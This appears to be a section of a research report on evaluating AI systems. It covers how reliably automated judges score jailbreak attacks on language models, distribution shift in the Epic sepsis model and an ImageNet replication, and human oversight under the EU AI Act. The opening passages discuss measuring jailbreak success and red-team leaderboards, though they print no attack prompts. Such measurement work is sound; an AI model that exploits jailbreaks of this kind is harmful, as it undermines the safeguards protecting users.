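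*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier trained for the task with three general chat models prompted to act as judges. The classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision), so it would overstate the number of successful attacks by about 17%. The chat models had similar or better precision but found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. The one that found the fewest would report about 7% of the true number of successful attacks.

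Even the wording of the judge's instructions affects the measured rate of harmful responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions with one judge model, which scored responses from six models. The measured rate moved by up to 24.2 percentage points. The range was 39.6 points for requests about copyright and zero for harassment. The order of the six models was much steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, or slightly less than one swapped pair out of 15. Rankings from a single study therefore deserve more trust than the percentages, at least where the models' scores are far apart.

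Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives similar advice, because applying one correction to every model can make equally good models appear different.

### How far people agree

All these error rates treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree about what is harmful. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa or with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that can handle more than two raters. Both equal 1 when raters agree perfectly.

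Reviewers agreed closely in three recent studies of jailbreaks. Agreement was 0.88 among nine MLCommons reviewers who judged whether 40 responses were violations, and 0.82 among three annotators who labelled the 400 responses that Mu later used. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports a kappa of 0.80 for pairs of labellers from FAR.AI's own team of attack testers.

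Other studies found much less agreement. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, kappa averaged 0.31. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for a 2023 safety data set with 123 ratings per item. The high scores come mostly from small teams with detailed instructions, but those teams also had easier questions, since whether a response helps with a crime is usually clearer than whether it demeans someone. These figures therefore can't show how much the training helped.

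Disagreement of this kind can change the result. The annotators in *DisaBench* disagreed about 143 of 525 responses. Of the responses they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful, but after another person settled the disputes, the figure for all 525 was 23.6%.

Reviewers can also agree that a response is a violation but disagree about why. One may object to its approving tone and another to its instructions. Agreement among the MLCommons reviewers was only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Those figures come from a trial on 40 responses. A single reviewer labelled the rest of the sample, so the level of agreement on it is unknown.

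But low agreement isn't always a problem. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses from four models, and alpha ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The most common disagreement across all models was whether a response was a refusal or a harmless answer, which doesn't affect the count of harmful responses.

Some responses may have no single correct label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labeled 240 responses, many of them chosen because automated judges had disagreed on them. Even after discussing their differences, the two considered only 132 responses clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, matched them on 103 of those, or 78%. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that researchers should allow for several defensible ratings when they choose a judge. In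 its experiments, the judge selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several ratings.

People also make plain mistakes. FAR.AI's judge disagreed with the first human label on 84 of 600 responses. Reviewers rechecked these without seeing either verdict and changed 18 of the human labels, which raised the judge's measured agreement with people from 86% to 89%. The first labellers had marked five responses from GPT-5.5 as successful attacks, and the review overturned all five. But the team rechecked only the disagreements, so it missed any response that both the judge and the labeller got wrong, and the 89% is probably a little too high.

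### The case for automated judges

The best argument for automated judges is that people can't read this much text. In the first round of its test, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks with 40 requests on each of four models, which produced about 240,000 responses. At two minutes per response, one person would need 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, to read them. An automated judge can also apply the same written rule to every response, and other researchers can rerun it if its developers publish the model and instructions. MLCommons withholds both to prevent developers from tuning their models to score well with its judge.

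Judges also improve when their designers break the question down. Mu gave five of the six judges the same underlying model, so that differences between those five came mainly from their scoring rules. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores the response on each and adds up the weighted scores. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. JADES's designers had built the first set themselves, but not the second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, did much worse, and more than a third of its flags on the second set were wrong. (A judge that flagged nothing would have been right about 78% of that set, so accuracy alone says little there.)

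FAR.AI also uses a rule with three conditions. Its judge flags a response only if the response complies with the request, stays on the subject and contains enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. In the human-labelled sample, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of harmful ones. The miss rate ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology.

FAR.AI counts an attack as "universal" only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a subject, which largely prevents isolated false alarms from affecting the result. Missed successes matter more, because with the judge's average error rates, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some successful attacks, but argue that the comparison between models still holds because the judge's error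 rates were similar across them. They could check the rate of missed successes for only two of the four models in the labelled sample, because after the review the sample contained no successful attacks on the other two.

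## A sepsis alarm and a rebuilt image test: measuring a change in the data

Distribution shift is one likely reason automated judges did worse on attacked outputs than on their developers' test sets, and it may have upset the balance of Amsterdam's welfare model. An evaluator who suspects a shift can choose from many formulas for the distance between two data sets, but the distance alone doesn't show whether a model still works.

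### Three kinds of change

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Suppose a model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs and blood tests. The data can change in three ways:

- The inputs change. The hospital admits more elderly patients, but any given set of readings carries the same risk as before.
- The outcome rate changes. Sepsis becomes more common, but patients who develop it have the same readings as earlier ones did.
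- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Doctors start giving antibiotics sooner, so readings that used to precede sepsis now often don't.

One event can cause all three. If sepsis becomes twice as common, more patients will have abnormal readings, and an abnormal reading will also be more likely to mean sepsis.

The total variation distance is a simple measure of how much the inputs have changed. For patients divided into groups, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's old and new shares of the patients, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The made-up model below predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month.

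| | Original hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients under 65 | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| Share of patients 65 or over | 20% | 80% | 22% |
| Accuracy, under 65 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 65 or over | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Distance from original | – | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Hospital A's patients are very different from the original ones, but the model works equally well for both age groups, so its accuracy stays the same. Hospital B has almost the original mix of ages, but it sends younger patients home earlier. Their test results therefore no longer mean what they did in the original data, and the model's accuracy falls by 31 percentage points.

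The effect also depends on the model. Another model might be right about 98% of younger patients and 58% of older ones, which also gives 90% accuracy at the original hospital. At hospital A its accuracy would fall to 66%, although the distance is still 0.60.

If an evaluator measured the distance over outcomes as well as inputs, accuracy could never change by more than that distance. A distance of 0.02 would limit the loss to two percentage points. But anyone who knows the outcomes can calculate the accuracy directly. When the outcome is rare, a small distance can also allow a model to miss every case. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that had caught every case could miss them all at a distance of 0.03.

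An organisation that follows NIST's advice to set an acceptable amount of shift must therefore do so for a particular model and task, by stating how much performance it is willing to lose.

### The Epic sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

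In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

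The alerts added even less to what doctors already knew. Only 183 of the sepsis patients, or 7%, were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

The Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on new patients, but they also changed the definition of success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed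 the study. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 can't be used to measure distribution shift, because nobody has separated the effect of the new patients from that of the new definition.

### Alerts that follow the doctor

A later study shows how much the time window matters. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They used each patient's highest score every time, but took it from a progressively shorter part of the stay.

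| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

"Acted" means that a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which suggests that somebody already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's prescription could raise the score and trigger an alert about a patient the doctor was already treating. The evaluation would count that alert as a success.

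Some of the fall may have occurred because leaving out later scores also leaves out later test results, and any model does worse with less information, as Kamran and colleagues noted. But an AUC of 0.47 means that the scores were no better than chance at the one stage when an alert could have told a clinician something new.

An October 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, mistakes the model's AUC of 0.87 for a detection rate, stating that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients "in 87% of cases". The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases, most of them too late to help.

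### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. It uses Sepsis-3, a definition common in research that requires signs of a suspected infection and failing organs. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

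Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model to its own patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
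| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians acted. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

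The 60% overstates the model's usefulness because it excludes some sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, which means the model gave a usable warning for about 42% (0.6 × 0.7) of all cases there.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) kept the patients and scores the same and changed only the definition of sepsis. The new version ran silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, so no alert could influence a doctor, and the study recorded 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. The last column below is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all possible thresholds.

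| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Rating hospitals' quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research; training this model | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing the definition of sepsis from SEP-1 to Sepsis-3 more than doubles the number of cases in the same patients. A hospital that switched definitions halfway through a year could easily mistake the change in case numbers for a shift in the data. The definition under which the model performs best also depends on the metric, since its AUC is highest with SEP-1 and its average precision is highest with Sepsis-3.

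Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed no worse when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is true if recognition means ordering antibiotics or a blood culture. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although average precision rose.

Results also depend on whether evaluators count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a version without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when each patient's highest score counted once. The researchers also checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, and by that measure the AUC was 0.62. There were about 6 false alerts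 for every true one by the first method and 24 by the second. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts, and when the researchers silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. A false alert could then block a correct one during those eight hours.

The 0.62 probably understates performance at hospitals that train the model locally. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours and got 0.84. But the hourly method is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses have to respond to each alert, not to the highest score of a whole stay.

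TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a 2026 meta-analysis in which Epic's sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The reply is fair for hospitals that have upgraded, but many had not by August 2025.

### Who tests the model on local patients

Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients, and Epic says it gives customers the same advice. In a 2023 survey, 65% of non-federal US hospitals used predictive models built into their records software, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Only 44% of those hospitals had tested the models locally for bias.

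MedTech Dive reports that 79% of these hospitals had models from their records vendor, 59% had models from other companies, and a little over half had developed some of their own. Hospitals with their own models were more likely to test locally for accuracy and bias, perhaps because staff who can build a model can also test one.

The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) extends the survey by a year. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025), which draws on the brief, reports that most hospitals now evaluate their AI tools, with varying thoroughness, and that most divide responsibility among several parties. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* lists executives, clinical leaders and special AI committees among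 them. Large, urban and system-owned hospitals were more likely to test locally than small, rural or independent ones.

Small hospitals also have fewer cases to test with. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months by the Sepsis-3 definition, and only 19 by the SEP-1 definition. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for average precision under SEP-1 ran from 0.04 to 0.24.

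The surveys are weak evidence about quality, because hospitals reported on themselves and could say they had evaluated a model after running very different tests. One hospital might calculate a patient-level AUC and report an excellent 0.86, while another might check every alert and find 24 false ones for each true one.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

The 2021 test of the sepsis model used a different hospital, different patients and a different definition of sepsis from Epic's own tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead followed the original procedure as closely as they could to build a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the original test pictures for years, so the classifiers' high scores might have depended on those particular pictures.

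They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. The pictures were shown in grids of 48, and at least ten paid online annotators looked at each grid and selected the pictures that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. The share of annotators who select a picture is its selection frequency. To make the new set as hard as the old one, the team matched these frequencies. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures also had to fall in that range.

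Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance couldn't explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point.

The team also built two test sets with easier rules for choosing pictures. All three sets came from the same Flickr pool, and the team removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

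| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take any picture with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the full range among the neural networks tested, excluding the very oldest designs. The original pictures had an average frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been slightly easier than the original, but it was much harder.

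### How ten annotators made the test harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found most of the explanation in the matching. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would select it. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low.
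2. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures for agreement, so most of them have high true frequencies. The unfiltered Flickr pictures are more often confusing or irrelevant.
3. When a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both score 7 out of 10, the Flickr picture is therefore more likely to have been lucky and the ImageNet picture unlucky.
4. Matching the two by their scores puts pictures with lower true frequencies into the new test set. Classifiers do worse on such pictures, so accuracy falls.

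The effect can be large. Suppose every picture is either clear, so that 90% of people would select it, or unclear, so that 50% would. Clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet and 20% of the Flickr pool. A clear picture gets exactly 7 votes out of 10 about 5.7% of the time, and an unclear one 11.7% of the time. Among pictures with 7 votes, 66% of those from ImageNet are clear and their average true frequency is 0.76, compared with 11% and 0.54 for those from Flickr.

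Using more annotators reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model in which the new test set is a mixture of the intended pictures and ordinary Flickr pictures. With n annotators, the share of intended pictures is n / (n + α + β), where α and β describe how frequencies vary in the Flickr pool. If α and β are both 2, the share is 71% with ten annotators and 91% with forty.

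Nobody could have spotted the bias by rechecking the scores used for matching, because the matching made those scores agree. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins and two-headed coins ten times each. A fair coin that lands heads all ten times has the same record as a two-headed one, and only new flips can tell them apart.

They therefore showed both sets of pictures to 40 new annotators each. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder after all. Both figures were higher than in 2019, probably because the team accepted only annotators with good records. But the bias also appeared in the 2019 data. When the researchers repeated the matching with five annotators per picture instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, which is consistent with their explanation.

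Finally, they estimated what accuracy would have been if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new pictures by the 40-annotator scores cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Correcting for the remaining noise with a standard method, the jackknife, reduced it to 4.6. Using a statistical model of the true frequencies instead gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By that estimate, about 8 of the original 11.7 points came from how the 2019 team used its annotators' votes.

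The exact split depends on the statistical model, and some of the remaining 3.6 points may have similar causes. The model doesn't account for some annotators selecting more pictures than others, whatever the pictures show. Standards may also have changed since the original ImageNet, whose pictures have now been accepted by both the old annotators and the new ones. The rest could come from a real shift or from familiarity with the old test. The reanalysis means that the 2019 result mostly measured how clear the pictures were, although the classifiers are still no better at unclear pictures.

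### Rankings that survive a shift

In the 2019 study, the classifiers' ranking hardly changed between the old test and the new one. New accuracy was close to 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points, so a classifier that improved from 75% to 80% on the old test would improve from about 63% to 69% on the new one. If years of tuning had only fitted classifiers to the quirks of the old pictures, later classifiers should have gained less on the new test than on the old. After the correction by Engstrom and colleagues, the slope was 1.01, which is still no sign of smaller gains on the new test. But an equal loss for every classifier would not have changed the slope, so the study can't rule one out.

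Recht and colleagues suggest a simple reason for the pattern. Suppose each picture has a difficulty and each classifier a skill s. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability. A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every accuracy but leaves the order of the classifiers unchanged.

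This works only if the same cases are hard for all the models. Suppose one sepsis model relies on antibiotic orders and another on vital signs. The first may be more accurate than the second at a hospital where doctors prescribe early, and less accurate at one where they prescribe late. Amartya Sanyal and colleagues reported in 2024 that mislabelled data, combined with irrelevant features that models can pick up, can reverse the pattern, so that the models that score best on old data do worst on new data. A buyer can usually trust a ranking from elsewhere more than the accuracy figure, but neither can replace a local test.

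### What a drift alarm can tell a reviewer

A drift alarm is software that compares a model's recent inputs with older ones and warns staff when the two differ by more than a set limit. It doesn't need outcomes, so it can go off before anyone knows which patients became ill. But in the example at the start of this section, it would have gone off at hospital A, where nothing was wrong, and probably not at hospital B.

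An alarm based on statistical significance also depends on the sample size. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 20% to 21%, a comparison of 100,000 old and 100,000 new patients gives a z of 5.5, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. With 100 patients in each group, a rise from 20% to 30% gives a z of only 1.6, which is below the threshold.

Hospitals can monitor a model's performance directly once they know the outcomes. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no drift. They had about 240 Sepsis-3 cases a week, but their two smallest hospitals together had only about four a week, too few for a useful weekly AUC.

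Clinicians' decisions also affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, those orders can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but found no noticeable change in recorded sepsis rates after hospitals switched to the new version.

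A reviewer who receives an alarm therefore has to find out what changed and whether it matters. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but it also notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources. The hospital could not have learned which problem it had by measuring how much its April patients differed from its March patients.

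## Human oversight under the EU AI Act and what studies of reviewers found

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require that people can step in, as the Michigan hospital did with its sepsis alerts, whenever an organisation uses a "high-risk" system. Most tools that score borrowers, rank job applicants or assess claims for public benefits are high-risk, and so is AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, and a city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both.

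### Five articles without a metric

Five articles of the Act cover the properties discussed so far and the people who check them.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10: data | Providers examine their data for biases likely to harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against them | Which error rate to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable |
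| 13: transparency | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | How to test an explanation |
| 14: human oversight | People can understand, monitor and override the system, "as appropriate and proportionate" | How many mistakes they should catch |
| 15: accuracy and robustness | The system reaches an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The metric, the perturbation set and the acceptable loss under distribution shift |
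| 26: deployers | Deployers give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | How to tell whether somebody is competent |

The wording on bias appears in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by Davenport, the convenor of a European standards working group. Under that wording, Amsterdam might have met the bias requirement with Smart Check before the pilot, because it had looked for bias and corrected what it found. It could have argued this using any of the four error rates it considered.

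Article 15 comes closest to requiring a number. Providers must state a system's accuracy and the metrics they used in its instructions, but they choose the metrics. Results for Epic's first sepsis model varied widely depending on which of its scores evaluators counted, and a company could truthfully publish the highest result.

Article 14 is the most detailed of the five. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this second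 check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, arguing that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can put a warning about automation bias in the manual, but the deployer decides how long a caseworker has to read a file. Article 26 partly fills this gap by making deployers responsible for training and support, though it sets no minimum time for a decision.

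The open wording makes sense because the same articles apply to loans, job applications and medical devices, and no single error rate would suit all of them. The legislators left the details to technical standards and, where those don't cover them, to the provider.

### Late standards and later deadlines

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act. The presumption matters more because providers of most systems on the Act's own list, including credit and hiring tools, assess their own compliance.

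European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the delays. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies the first one as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Such a standard covers how a company organises and documents its work, so a provider still can't look up which fairness metric to use.

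Until the standards are ready, *Data and data governance guideline*, from the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA, offers non-binding recommendations. It also lists several draft standards, including a "trustworthiness framework" numbered prEN 18229. The people who write these drafts may make choices that the legislators avoided, and outsiders can't easily follow their work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about the process.

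The delays also led the EU to postpone the high-risk duties, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an unchanged credit model from 2026 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a welfare office's model, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

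The amendments left Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 unchanged but weakened the more general duty in Article 4, which had required every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must now only "take measures to support" its development, and they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Legislators made the change because they thought the old duty didn't suit all organisations and burdened small firms. Article 26 still sets a stricter competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

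Another change makes bias easier to measure. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems. They may use such data only if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data would be adequate, and they must delete it afterwards. An employer could therefore test a purchased hiring tool for ethnic bias, but Article 4a doesn't require it to.

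Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. That is right about metrics, because the postponement gives the standards bodies another year or more to decide what "appropriate" means, but the Act is no more precise than before.

### Twenty-six people choose fairness metrics

If neither the law nor a standard names a metric, somebody in or around the organisation has to choose one. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave this job to people with no training in AI. The participants assessed a logistic regression that sorted applicants from the German credit data into good and bad risks with 76% accuracy. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher. They picked the features on which the model should treat people fairly, chose a metric for each and set the largest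 deviation they would accept. Software explained eight metrics with text and charts, and participants could also invent their own.

The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the responses of 26. They excluded the other four, who cared about which facts the model should use rather than how its results differed between people. Those 26 made 128 pairings of a feature with a metric.

| Metric | What it compares | Times chosen |
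|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The answer for one person before and after changing only the feature in question | 31 |
| Custom | Usually a combination of existing metrics | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Each group's approval rate among creditworthy people | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Each group's approval rate among people alike in some relevant way | 18 |
| Consistency | The answers for similar people | 18 |
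| Equalized odds | Each group's approval rates among creditworthy people and among the rest | 10 |
| Predictive equality or the outcome test | Each group's approval rate among uncreditworthy people, or the share of those approved who are creditworthy | 3 |
| Demographic parity | Each group's overall approval rate | 0 |

Nobody chose demographic parity, although New York City requires employers to publish it as a ratio. Only six people used the same metric or combination of metrics for every feature. Ten used three different metrics each, and two used four.

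A person may reasonably switch between metrics, for example by wanting equal error rates for foreign workers and also wanting the model to ignore whether an applicant gave a telephone number. Disagreement between people about the same feature is harder to resolve. The group used seven metrics for gender, and a bank that asked its customers for guidance would still have to decide whose answer to follow.

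Some of the participants' choices also have drawbacks they may not have seen. The most popular metric, as the software defined it, tests a model by changing one feature and keeping everything else the same. Any model that doesn't use gender or nationality as an input will pass for those features. Amsterdam's original welfare model would have passed for both gender and nationality, yet it was biased against people with a non-Western nationality.

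Participants set strict limits. Those who chose equalized odds for foreign workers accepted an average deviation of 3.2%, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. But only 37 of the 1,000 people in the data are recorded as not being foreign workers, so a test set of 200 would contain about seven of them. That is too few to check a 3.2% limit, because a different prediction for one of the seven would change the group's approval rate by about 14 percentage points.

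Nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. One thought that a model that met either counterfactual fairness or consistency would also meet the other. That is wrong, because a model that ignores gender can still approve one applicant and reject a nearly identical one just below the cut-off. Participants still disagreed on a metric after two hours of individual help. The study had no comparison group and many of its participants were young graduates, so it can't show how a wider public would choose.

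### Practitioners and the reports they read

Developers aren't always better prepared. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), 26 software practitioners from 23 countries described how they handle fairness. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy or were unsure what fairness meant and how to measure it. Many later gave more nuanced accounts of it, covering data, model behaviour and ethics. But their projects checked fairness inconsistently and often put performance, deadlines or missing features first, so lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. The data scientists described earlier, who faced conflicting explanations, also often had no principled way to choose between them.

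Even a competent audit can mislead its reader. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare five ways of training a model and recommend one. When Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning an audit with complete labels on a fresh sample of the data changed it more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, so the first figure does not by itself show that missing labels made the audit unreliable. An official who receives a single audit report cannot tell how much the result varies from run to run unless the auditor reports it.

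### How good an override has to be

Overseers mostly deal with individual outputs, and improving on a tool by overriding some of them is harder than it looks. Suppose a tool that gives yes-or-no answers is right in 85 of 100 cases. Someone who overrides 20 answers at random will, on average, correct three mistakes and spoil 17 right answers, which lowers accuracy to 71%. Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. Since only 15% of the tool's answers are wrong, the person has to find cases in which errors are over three times as common as average.

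Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether people can do this in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). Several hundred online workers read short descriptions of real criminal defendants and estimated the risk that each would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Those who also saw a computer's risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the computer alone. Participants were poor judges of their own accuracy and of the computer's. The score's effect also differed by race, raising estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for White defendants.

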